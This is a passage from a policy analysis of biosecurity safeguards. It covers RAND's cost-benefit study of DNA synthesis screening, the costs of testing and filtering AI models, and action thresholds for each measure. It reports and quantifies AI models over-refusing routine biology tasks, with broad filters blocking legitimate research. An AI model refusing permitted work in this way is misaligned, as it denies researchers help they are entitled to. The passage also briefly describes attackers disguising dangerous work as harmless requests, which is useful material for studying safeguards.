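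The €1,000 figure depends on what researchers do if they can't get the order. They might make the sequence themselves, find a seller that does not screen, move the work abroad or abandon it. RAND estimates the cost of each response, including lost tax revenue and wages if the work leaves the EU. For abandoned work, it assumes that biological research benefits humanity by 50 to 300 times what it costs, and that the EU's share of the benefit is proportional to its share of world output. The 90% interval for the result is €100 to €3,100 per order.

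The assumed 0.6% fall in orders looks high. RAND calculates that private costs equal about 20% of what buyers spend on synthetic DNA and RNA, which is usually less than 1% of a research budget. Research costs would then usually rise by at most 0.2%, so a 0.6% fall implies that each 1% increase in costs reduces research by at least 3%. However, RAND does not fully count slower long-term innovation. It also interviewed only three suppliers, one user and one screening expert, so it has little evidence of how researchers would react.

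A customer review may cost less than €100. RAND reports that some companies can check a customer for $20, roughly 80% less. If all of the companies' screening costs fell by 80%, the mandatory policy would cost about €216 million a year less, or about a third less. Clear rules could lower costs too. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest cost of screening today is uncertainty about what counts as good enough. Hovde and colleagues also suggest exempting researchers who are already registered to work with dangerous agents, which would spare them repeated checks.

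### Where the benefits come from

RAND models large pandemics, smaller epidemics that spread worldwide, agricultural disasters and incidents that do not spread. Large pandemics account for about 96% of the mandatory policy's benefits in 2036. RAND measures deaths and illness in quality-adjusted life years, then adds economic losses and the loss of research that would stop if a public backlash followed the event.

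In the model, the chance of a large human-caused pandemic in 2027 averages 1%, and one would cost the EU €12 trillion to €28 trillion. At the midpoint of €20 trillion, the expected loss is €200 billion a year. RAND attributes roughly half the risk to accidents and half to attacks.

Mandatory screening stops 35% of attacks in the model, and 35% of €100 billion is €35 billion. But RAND credits the policy with only €1.8 billion from attacks in 2027, mostly because an EU rule can affect only attacks that use DNA or RNA ordered in the EU. RAND starts from the EU's share of world orders and lowers it for attacks, because the EU has had relatively few terrorist attacks. It raises the share for accidents, because the EU has relatively many high-security laboratories. The benefit from preventing accidents in 2027 is €1.2 billion. About half of the accident risk comes from laboratories with permission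 to handle dangerous agents, and screening would not stop their orders.

RAND's estimate of a €20 trillion loss to the EU looks high. Viscusi estimated the cost of reported COVID-19 deaths in all countries outside the United States at $16.7 trillion, and RAND's figure is about half of the $38 trillion middle estimate of the pandemic's worldwide cost. However, RAND leaves out the harm that an EU rule would prevent outside the EU, which lowers its estimate of the rule's benefits.

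### Break-even points and sensitivity

RAND calculated how much each of four inputs would have to change, with the others held constant, for the mandatory policy's net benefit in 2036 to fall to zero.

| Input | RAND's main assumption | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a large pandemic caused by people, in 2027 | 1% | 0.06% |
| Harm to the EU from one such event | €12 trillion to €28 trillion | €1 trillion |
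| Compliance with the rule | Near-universal | 20% |
| Research that stops or leaves the EU | 0.6% | 11% |

The break-even values, which suggest a large margin of safety, are inconsistent with RAND's main results. Benefits in 2036 are almost proportional to the chance of a pandemic. If that chance were 0.06%, the benefits would be about €540 million, well below the cost of €980 million. The main results imply a break-even chance of about 0.14%.

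The break-even calculations probably include the extra benefit from other countries' buyers facing the same checks, which raises RAND's estimate of the net gain in 2036 from €4.6 billion to €7.2 billion. Each 1% of research lost costs about €0.7 billion that year, so the 11% break-even for lost research fits the higher estimate much better than the lower one, which would give about 7%.

RAND's sensitivity tables list the inputs that affect each result most, measured by elasticity. An elasticity of 100% means the result changes in proportion to the input. For the mandatory policy's benefits, compliance has the highest elasticity, at 141%. The chance of a pandemic and the harm from COVID-19 are both at 96%. The size of the EU market is at 100%, but RAND notes that a larger market also raises costs, so the ratio of benefits to costs stays much the same.

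Total cost is most sensitive to the share of reviewed orders that companies release, with an elasticity of 156%. If this share fell from 97% to 96%, rejections would rise by a third and total costs by about 1.6%. The elasticity is 91% for the chance that an order is flagged and 89% for the time needed to check a flagged customer. The 89% is surprising, since company screening makes up only about 41% of the cost in 2036. If the 89% is right, making checks 80% cheaper would cut the total cost by about 70%, instead of the third that a 41% share implies.

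The benefits of voluntary guidance depend most on the share of attackers who would look for an EU company that does not screen (an elasticity of about 290%). Nobody has good data on that share, so the estimate for voluntary guidance is much less reliable than its narrow range of costs suggests.

### The forecast behind the 1% chance

RAND bases its estimate of the chance of a pandemic on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which it cites as showing a 1.5% yearly chance of an event about as harmful as COVID-19. But the forecasters were asked about an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and COVID-19 caused 22.1 million excess deaths. RAND lowers the figure to 1% without presenting this as a correction for the difference in size, and neither its cost-benefit chapter nor its methods annex makes one.

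The size of the error depends on the average death toll of epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Glennerster and colleagues' distribution of natural epidemics gives a mean of about 3.5 million deaths a year for epidemics above that level, or 47% of COVID-19's yearly toll in 2020 and 2021. Righetti's average for a deliberately released virus that takes off is 2.5 million deaths in total, or 11% of COVID-19's total.

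The 1.5% probability is also open to question. It depended on AI matching the virologists, but after AI had done so, the institute's later panel gave a median forecast of 0.3%.

The table shows how the mandatory policy's average yearly benefit changes with these inputs. It scales only the part from large pandemics and keeps the cost at €660 million.

| Yearly chance in 2027 | Average harm compared with COVID-19 | Yearly benefit | Benefit per €1 |
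|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% (RAND's assumption) | €4.1 billion | €6.2 |
| 1% | 47% | €2.0 billion | €3.0 |
| 1% | 11% | €0.6 billion | €0.9 |
| 0.3% | 100% | €1.3 billion | €2.0 |
| 0.3% | 47% | €0.7 billion | €1.1 |
| 0.3% | 11% | €0.3 billion | €0.5 |

Correcting the harm estimate alone can push the policy slightly below break-even, and correcting both inputs leaves it close to break-even or well below. The lowest figures are probably too pessimistic, because the 0.3% is a median and the mean is likely to be higher. Scaling harm by deaths also understates the economic damage from smaller epidemics, because lost output falls more slowly than deaths. Cheaper reviews would improve the result in every row. A benefit-cost ratio between 1 and 3 is easier to defend than RAND's 6.

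Counting harm outside the EU would change the answer more. The EU produces about a sixth of world output. If losses elsewhere are proportional to output, the worldwide benefit from preventing large pandemics is about six times the EU's, and the policy passes in every row of the table. The EU would bear the cost, but most of the benefit would go to people outside it.

### The UK study and the funding of both studies

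The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published its *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK* in December 2025. According to Hovde and colleagues, the analysis followed the standard government method and found that mandatory screening of orders over 50 base pairs would yield about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and would be good value under most reasonable assumptions. The centre presented the study to the UK science department in January 2026, but the minister took no position on its findings when answering Parliament.

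RAND adapted its EU model from the UK one, and the economist Richard Bruns is an author of both studies. An error in the shared structure would affect both, so their agreement that screening saves more than it costs is weak confirmation.

If each government counts only its own losses, a screening rule should have a higher ratio of benefits to costs in a larger market. The benefit depends on the share of the world's orders the rule covers and on how much harm the country would suffer. A country with a tenth of the EU's orders and a tenth of its potential losses would get about a hundredth of the benefit for about a tenth of the cost. Hovde and colleagues expect the ratio to be at least as high in the United States as in the UK, partly because larger US companies can spread fixed costs over more orders.

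RAND paid for the EU study from its own income and from donations, including a gift from Sentinel Bio, which works to expand screening. RAND describes the study as commissioned by Sentinel Bio, but also says that it initiated the research independently and that donors have no influence over its findings. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which include screening by more than 80% of suppliers and easy, cheap access to DNA for legitimate customers.

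Hovde and colleagues argue for a screening mandate and do not say who funded the UK study. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has published proposals for putting screening into practice since 2023. Reviewers without a stake in the question may be hard to find, since fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security, according to IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*. RAND offers its full spreadsheet on request, so anyone who doubts the 1% chance can change it and recalculate the result.

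## What testing, filtering and withholding AI models costs

RAND could estimate the cost of DNA screening from figures companies already track, such as order numbers and the time it takes to check a customer. Fewer such figures exist for safeguards on AI models. Budgets and developers' own reports give a fair idea of what testing and filtering cost to run, which is little compared with the possible losses from an epidemic. The largest drawback of the safeguards is that they delay or prevent some medical research. Nobody has measured this effect, so any estimate depends on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research and how much of that work the safeguards block.

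### Testing models

Most biological tests of AI models are sets of questions or computer tasks, and they cost little to make. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 prompts for checking which biological requests a model refuses. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review. If each prompt took five hours of expert time at $100 an hour, the set cost about $270,000.

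Running such tests costs even less. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 combinations of models and software on 107 biology tasks, three times each, or 5,136 runs. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 at $10 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $50 per million written. At those prices, a run that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $3, and 5,136 such runs would cost about $15,000.

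Laboratory trials are much more expensive. Each of the 153 participants in the Active Site trial could work for up to 156 hours. Paying them $25 an hour would cost at most $600,000, and the bench space, materials and supervision would probably cost more. If everything came to $20,000 a person, the trial cost about $3 million. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many in total. At $20,000 a person, that would cost about $13 million.

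Marshall and colleagues add that such trials are slow and face ethical constraints. The results of the Active Site trial came out in 2026, after developers had released better models than the ones it tested.

Governments also pay for testing. In the United States, the main body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's current budget at about $15 million a year, which combines a $10 million appropriation with half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year, and that a center able to do everything in the government's AI plan would need at least $84 million.

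The $84 million includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and following the progress of AI, and smaller amounts for recruiting experts and sharing results. Most of the money is for people. IFP sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $6 million. It also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its budget to testing AI as the UK government does. That figure reflects British priorities more than what the work requires.

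These budgets also cover cyberattacks, hidden flaws in foreign models and international standards. If a third of the work concerns biology, the biological part costs about $5 million a year now and would cost $28 million in the larger version.

Some critics of AI regulation support this kind of spending. In *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin (2025) argue that there is very little evidence about whether to regulate AI, or what to regulate. They want the government to measure first, using methods developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

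### Complying with AI laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable models must also test them and reduce serious risks.

There seem to be no official estimates of what testing, filtering and withholding AI models costs developers. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act predates the rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added later. California's legislature reviews the fiscal effects of bills mainly to estimate costs to the state.

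Staffing gives a rough estimate of what testing and reporting cost. IFP calculates that a senior government specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and the leading AI companies pay more. If ten companies each needed 10 to 40 people to run biological tests and meet the reporting rules, at $350,000 to $700,000 per person, the total would be $35 million to $280 million a year. With 20 people per company at $500,000 per person, it would be $100 million. The laws add less than this, because the largest developers already had safety teams and published frameworks before the laws took effect.

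### Running filters

Developers usually filter requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read what a user asks and what the model answers, and block anything they judge dangerous. Classifiers use computing power on every exchange they check, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

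The overhead has fallen sharply since then. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a system that runs a lightweight check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation. This takes one-fortieth of the computation of running the second classifier on everything, and adds about 1% overhead. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

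If developers spend $50 billion a year running their leading models, classifiers with an overhead of 23.7% cost about $12 billion a year, and classifiers with an overhead of 1% cost $500 million. The $50 billion is an assumption, but the drop from 23.7% to about 1% matters more than the exact total. The classifiers also look for other dangers, such as cyberattacks. If biology accounts for between a quarter and all of the cost, filtering biological requests at 1% overhead costs $125 million to $500 million a year in computing.

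### Harmless requests that filters block

Almost everything a biology filter blocks is harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 90% of the dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 90 dangerous ones and about 500,000 harmless ones.

Classifiers that rarely flag harmless questions in ordinary traffic can still flag many from specialists. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* flagged 1.5% of the harmless chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, so the researchers expect the problem to shrink.

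Wintermute and colleagues measured how often AI systems refuse biology tasks, using 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones with a hazard hidden in the attached data. Depending on the model and software, systems refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. One routine task calls for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms, but the word "toxin" alone could set off a filter.

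Most of the refusals came from the developers' filters, before the model had processed the task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. The researchers chose routine tasks that tend to contain alarming words, so these percentages do not apply to biology in general. LatchBio, where several of the researchers work, sells software to biology laboratories and would benefit from fewer refusals.

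*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a request's topic on refusals from the effect of the task. It uses protein-design requests in groups of three that are identical except for the target, which is a human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled agents. The 19 models tested refused from 0.1% to 94.6% of the same requests. Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% fell under the same general reason, safety policy, so they probably came from a standard response rather than a judgment about each request.

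Stricter models were not always better at telling harmless targets from dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the most dangerous ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although it ranked seventh in overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and refused the most dangerous targets no more often. Its extra refusals therefore hindered researchers without adding protection on this test.

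*BioFirewall* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many of the toxins (76%) but far fewer of the harmless sequences (7%). Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing in either group.

Refusals do more damage when an AI system carries out a whole project. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated design process stops all of it. If a filter has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking each step of a ten-step project, the chance that it blocks at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

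### Claude Fable 5 and trusted access

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, most requests about biology and chemistry went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that filters of all kinds were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this average is a poor guide to how often they affected biologists. If 2% of all sessions were about biology and the filter caught every one, biology would add only two percentage points to the average.

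According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology requests at first because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Blocking was probably the cheaper choice. Suppose the model is worth $10 billion a month to its users and biology accounts for 5% of that. A two-month delay would cost users $20 billion, while blocking biology for two months would cost them at most $1 billion.

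In August, Anthropic retrained the filter, and in the company's own tests this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Most everyday health questions and schoolwork now get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The remaining 15% of diversions therefore mainly affect the people whose work is most valuable.

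Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that the same restrictions apply to the later Fable 5.1. The filter also reads files and search results, so material the user did not write can trigger it. Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter blocks before the model answers, to make organized attacks on the filter more expensive.

Researchers whose requests trigger the filter still get an answer from Opus, so they lose only the difference between Opus and Fable 5. That difference could be large for some work. Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards. The filters also make independent testing harder. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused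 some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

Trusted access reduces these losses by letting approved researchers past some of the filters. Marshall and colleagues propose three levels of access. Models would answer all general biology questions from anyone, answer questions about sensitive research methods only from verified scientists, and refuse a narrow set of the most dangerous requests from almost everyone.

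Anthropic's version is at an early stage. In August 2026, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists could use only its Opus-class models. It had also enrolled the first participants in a program, run with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its strongest models. Another program applies looser biology filters for verified life-science professionals.

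Vetting researchers costs little compared with the value of the research it could restore. At the $20 to $100 per check in RAND's study of DNA orders, vetting a million researchers would cost $20 million to $100 million. But some cases remain unclear even after close review. One News Page's *Anthropic Blocks Suspected Bioweapons-Related Claude AI Use* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the worrying research it blocked was legitimate. If it was, the block was an overreaction, and nobody will be able to confirm the loss.

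### Putting a value on lost research

The value of research that a limit delays or prevents is

lost value = B × s × d,

where B is the yearly benefit that biomedical research gains from the newest models compared with the models researchers would otherwise use, s is the share of that benefit that the limit blocks, and d is how long it blocks it, in years. A delay loses only the benefit during the delay. If a drug would bring patients benefits worth $6 billion a year and it arrives two months late, the loss is $1 billion.

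B has to be estimated from assumptions. Suppose the world spends $300 billion a year on biomedical research and each dollar produces $10 of benefit. RAND's EU study assumed benefits of 50 to 300 times the cost, but even a multiple of 50 across all biomedical research would give $15 trillion a year in benefits, about a seventh of world output. A lower multiple is more believable for research as a whole.

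The next assumption is how much the newest models add to the output of biomedical research. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that AI-designed drugs still need animal tests and human trials. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and AI makes one year of design work ten times faster, that saves about 11 months, or 7.5% of the total. Many projects would save less, and the weaker model would provide some of the speedup anyway. If the newest models add 2% to research output, B is 2% of $3 trillion, or $60 billion a year.

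The size of the loss then depends on the kind of limit:

- A narrow filter that blocks 0.5% of the benefit all year loses $0.3 billion.
- A broad filter that blocks 40% of it all year loses $24 billion.
- The same broad filter, with trusted access that restores 90% of the blocked work, loses $2.4 billion.
- A two-month delay for every biomedical user loses $10 billion each time, in addition to the losses in other fields.

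These figures could be several times too high or too low. If the newest models add between 0.5% and 5% to research output, and each dollar of research produces between $5 and $20 in benefits, B is between $7.5 billion and $300 billion. At a 3% discount rate, benefits that arrive ten years after the research are worth about a quarter less than immediate ones.

A developer's lost sales should not be added to these figures. When customers move to a competitor, the competitor gains most of what the developer loses. Society loses only the benefit that customers can't get elsewhere.

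### Counting the loss in lives

Critics of restrictions argue that delaying medical research causes deaths, just as an attack does. Wallsten and colleagues say that regulators must weigh the harms a rule might prevent against the innovation and benefits it might block. The Belfer Center report warns that overreaching rules could slow biomedical progress, though it calls for compulsory safeguards on advanced models and universal DNA screening. It notes that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2012, so a tool that reversed even part of this decline would be very valuable.

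If a death is valued at the worldwide average of about $2 million, the estimated loss of $24 billion a year from a broad filter is equivalent to 12,000 deaths a year. These are the same loss in different units, so an analyst should count only one of them.

The usual reply is that well-designed limits would affect very little research. Marshall and colleagues point out that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of biomedical articles concerns topics such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or engineering agents that could cause a pandemic. A narrow filter that blocks 0.5% of the benefit would result in the equivalent of about 150 deaths a year.

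The reply is convincing for narrow filters, but the filter on Fable 5 was broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a small set of requests related to biological weapons. It says it is no longer certain this is enough, because its models can now do more real scientific work and well-resourced attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Some ordinary research also looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

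The disagreement is therefore mostly about which attackers a filter has to stop. A narrow filter may be enough against a novice who asks for dangerous instructions directly. Stopping a trained biologist who breaks the work into harmless-looking requests requires a broader filter or a reliable way to identify legitimate users.

### Withholding weights, and why the protection fades

A developer can also let people use a model through its own service without releasing the weights, which hinders research less than withholding the model entirely. This still shuts out people who need their own copy, such as hospitals that cannot send patient records to an outside company and researchers who want to retrain the model on specialized data. If they account for 5% of B, withholding the weights costs $3 billion a year.

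That loss and the protection both last only until another developer releases a comparable model with open weights. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models why this tends to happen. Once a developer has demonstrated an ability, reproducing it gets cheaper as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. In Sytsma's model, people and organizations try to acquire the ability when it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, more of them want it than the authorities are prepared to allow, and stopping the rest takes more work. If that work becomes more than the authorities can sustain, the controls fail even though the policy has not changed.

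Suppose ten organizations would pay $100 million for a dangerous ability, 100 would pay at least $10 million and 1,000 would pay at least $1 million. Suppose also that the cost of acquiring it starts at $100 million and falls tenfold every two years. The number of organizations with a reason to acquire it then grows from 10 to 100 after two years and 1,000 after four. If the authorities tolerate five of them having the ability and spend $1 million a year monitoring each of the others, the yearly bill rises from $5 million to $95 million and then $995 million. During the third year, the bill would pass $200 million, and a government unwilling to spend more than that could no longer monitor all the others.

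Measures such as export controls on chips raise the cost of reproducing a model, but the extra time they buy is limited. If a control multiplies the cost by k, and the cost falls by a factor of h every year, the control delays each buyer by

log k / log h years.

A control that doubles the cost provides a year's delay if costs halve every year, but only six months if they fall fourfold every year. Sytsma recommends using this time to build defenses later on the path to harm, around the physical inputs that an attacker still needs. Synthesis screening is one such defense.

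Because a limit's protection fades, the limit may be worth its cost in the first year but not in the fifth. Suppose it costs the same each year but its protection halves every year. Over five years, it costs five times as much as in the first year but provides only about 1.9 times the protection (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625). Restricting a newer, more capable model starts a new period of protection, so a developer can justify restricting its latest model while dropping the limits on older ones.

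### What happened after the US restricted work on dangerous pathogens

Researchers have measured how an earlier set of biosecurity rules affected research. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Congress ordered a list of dangerous biological agents in 1996, with rules for transferring them. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it passed two much stricter laws, one of which restricted who could access the listed agents. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how government agencies that worked with these "select agents" then added their own, more stringent requirements.

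*Pathogen Security* cites a warning by the scientists Casadevall and Relman that the rules could hinder work on countermeasures against these agents and so make society more vulnerable. If they were right, a safeguard could raise L while lowering p, because fewer vaccines and treatments would be ready for the next epidemic.

Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, compared publication records for anthrax and Ebola with those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent. After 2002, anthrax and Ebola research had more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. But authors also joined and left these fields at a higher rate than in *Klebsiella* research, and each paper cost about two to five times as much in US funding as before.

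The rules probably caused only part of that two- to fivefold increase, so it is better treated as an upper limit on their effect. Funding for research on biological weapons rose steeply after the anthrax letters, and a sudden rise in funding usually produces fewer papers per dollar at first, because laboratories have to hire people and build facilities. The measure also counts minor and important papers equally.

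Even so, the precedent shows that rules covering a small part of biology can seriously damage that part. Suppose a rule doubles the cost of 0.5% of biomedical research, which now receives $1.5 billion a year. A fixed budget would then pay for half as much of that work. At $10 of benefit per dollar, the loss would be $7.5 billion a year, 25 times the $0.3 billion estimated for a narrow AI filter.

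Filters affect research differently from the select agent laws because they take away only AI's help, and researchers can go on working as before. The laws applied to the germs themselves, which researchers could not do without. As AI systems do more laboratory work, losing access to them will become more like losing access to the materials.

### Yearly costs

The table lists the measures from cheapest to most expensive, by the middle figure. The research losses use the range for B, $7.5 billion to $300 billion, and are based on much weaker evidence than the testing costs.

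| Measure | Range per year | Middle figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two laboratory trials | $3 million–$26 million | $13 million | Moderate: a real trial gives the size, but the cost per person is assumed |
| Biological testing by the US government | $5 million–$84 million | $28 million | Good for CAISI's budget; the share for biology is assumed |
| Testing and compliance staff at ten developers | $35 million–$280 million | $100 million | Weak: pay is based on government figures, and team sizes are assumed |
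| Computing for biology filters | $125 million–$500 million | $250 million | Moderate: developers measured the overhead, but total spending is assumed |
| Research lost to a narrow filter | $0.04 billion–$1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | Weak: experts agree that the affected share is small, but nobody has measured it |
| Research lost to a broad filter with trusted access | $0.3 billion–$12 billion | $2.4 billion | Weak: the access programs are new and have published no results on lost research |
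| Research lost by withholding weights | $0.4 billion–$15 billion | $3 billion | Very weak: the share of users who need their own copy is a guess |
| Biomedical research lost to one two-month delay a year | $1.3 billion–$50 billion | $10 billion | Very weak: leaves out losses in other fields |
| Research lost to a broad filter without trusted access | $3 billion–$120 billion | $24 billion | Weak: refusals are well documented, but their effect on research is assumed |

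## Calculating the action threshold for each measure

The safeguards differ in cost by a factor of several hundred, so they need very different probabilities of an attack to justify them. Dividing each measure's yearly cost by the loss it would prevent gives its action threshold, C/(rL). The calculations below cover four measures that governments could apply worldwide:

- **Testing:** governments and developers test new models for dangerous biological abilities.
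- **Filters:** developers run a broad biology filter, with trusted access for approved researchers.
- **Screening:** every seller of DNA and RNA must check orders and customers.
- **Long delay:** developers hold back each new leading model for six months.

### Putting the figures on the same basis

An epidemic that starts in one country can spread to all of them, so C, L and p have to be worldwide figures. They also have to cover the same period, here one year. The forecasts are mostly for 2028.

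For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, L is about $0.5 trillion. That consists of $0.2 trillion for the deaths, valued at the worldwide average of $2 million each, and about $0.3 trillion for lost output, which shrinks more slowly than deaths in smaller epidemics. For 2.5 million deaths, Righetti's average for a released virus that takes off, L is $6.4 trillion.

For a pandemic the size of COVID-19, L is $38 trillion, the middle estimate of that pandemic's cost, which includes an adjustment for age. Nobody knows how old the victims of an engineered virus would be. Without the adjustment, L would be about $60 trillion.

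The costs and risk reductions come from the earlier estimates, with some further assumptions:

- **Testing (C = $0.2 billion, r = 5%).** The middle figures for US government testing, staff at ten developers and laboratory trials add up to $0.14 billion, and the rest allows for other governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger US center with a clear mandate for large-scale risks, which would cost more. Testing prevents an attack only if the results lead someone to add a filter or hold back a model. The 5% is a guess that this happens in one case in 20.
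- **Filters (C = $2.7 billion, r = 35%).** The cost is $2.4 billion of lost research plus about $0.3 billion for computing and vetting. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies that private weights and protection against jailbreaks would together remove about 57% of the risk that AI adds, if they came before screening. If the two work equally well and independently, each removes about 35%. The figure would be lower if attackers could switch to an equally capable model with open weights.
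- **Screening (C = $4.5 billion, r = 35%).** RAND put the average cost of mandatory screening in the EU at €660 million a year. The EU produces about a sixth of world output, so a worldwide rule might cost €4 billion, or about $4.5 billion at $1.15 to the euro. RAND's model stops 35% of attacks, and a worldwide rule might stop more because it would also cover foreign suppliers.
- **Long delay (C = $90 billion, r = 50%).** Biomedical research would lose half of the $60 billion a year that it gains from the newest models. Other users would lose about $57 billion if one leading model is worth $10 billion a month and biology accounts for 5% of that. The 50% is generous, since attackers could still use older models during the delay.

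For testing, filters and delay, p is only the probability that AI adds, and r is the fraction of that added probability that the measure removes. For screening, which also stops attackers who never used AI, p covers all deliberate epidemics.

| Yearly probability of an epidemic | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by AI | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.95% |
| All deliberate epidemics | 0.17% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

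The low figures combine Righetti's model with the small uplift novices got in the Active Site trial. The middle figures come from the experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model. The high figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario in which half of non-experts can make a virus. Its 0.3% baseline includes accidents, and the 1.1% is based on the assumption, which RAND also makes, that accidents make up half of the baseline.

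These probabilities cover any epidemic that kills more than roughly 100,000 people, and very few of those would be as bad as COVID-19. Righetti's range implies a share of about 1.4%, and Glennerster and colleagues' formula for natural epidemics implies about 4%, assuming that each epidemic lasts two years. If the share is 2.5%, the middle forecast for a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is 0.013% a year from AI-enabled attacks and 0.015% a year from all deliberate attacks.

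### The twelve thresholds

| Measure | Event | C per year | r | L | Loss ratio (L/C) | Action threshold | Middle forecast (low to high) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 100,000 deaths | $0.2 billion | 5% | $0.5 trillion | 2,500 | 0.8% | 0.5% (0.02% to 0.95%) | Passes only on the high forecast |
| Testing | 2.5 million deaths | $0.2 billion | 5% | $6.4 trillion | 32,000 | 0.06% | 0.5% (0.02% to 0.95%) | Passes |
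| Testing | COVID-sized | $0.2 billion | 5% | $38 trillion | 190,000 | 0.011% | 0.013% (0.0005% to 0.024%) | Passes narrowly |
| Filters | 100,000 deaths | $2.7 billion | 35% | $0.5 trillion | 190 | 1.5% | 0.5% (0.02% to 0.95%) | Fails |
| Filters | 2.5 million deaths | $2.7 billion | 35% | $6.4 trillion | 2,400 | 0.12% | 0.5% (0.02% to 0.95%) | Passes |
| Filters | COVID-sized | $2.7 billion | 35% | $38 trillion | 14,000 | 0.020% | 0.013% (0.0005% to 0.024%) | Passes only on the high forecast |
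| Screening | 100,000 deaths | $4.5 billion | 35% | $0.5 trillion | 110 | 2.6% | 0.6% (0.17% to 1.1%) | Fails |
| Screening | 2.5 million deaths | $4.5 billion | 35% | $6.4 trillion | 1,400 | 0.20% | 0.6% (0.17% to 1.1%) | Passes |
| Screening | COVID-sized | $4.5 billion | 35% | $38 trillion | 8,400 | 0.034% | 0.015% (0.004% to 0.028%) | Fails |
| Long delay | 100,000 deaths | $90 billion | 50% | $0.5 trillion | 6 | 36% | 0.5% (0.02% to 0.95%) | Fails |
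| Long delay | 2.5 million deaths | $90 billion | 50% | $6.4 trillion | 71 | 2.8% | 0.5% (0.02% to 0.95%) | Fails |
| Long delay | COVID-sized | $90 billion | 50% | $38 trillion | 420 | 0.47% | 0.013% (0.0005% to 0.024%) | Fails |

The rows for 2.5 million deaths matter most. Because 2.5 million is the average toll, multiplying its cost by the chance of any epidemic gives the whole expected loss. The rows for 100,000 deaths assume every epidemic is that mild, and the COVID-sized rows count only the worst epidemics. A measure can therefore fail in both of those sets of rows and still be worth its cost, as screening does.

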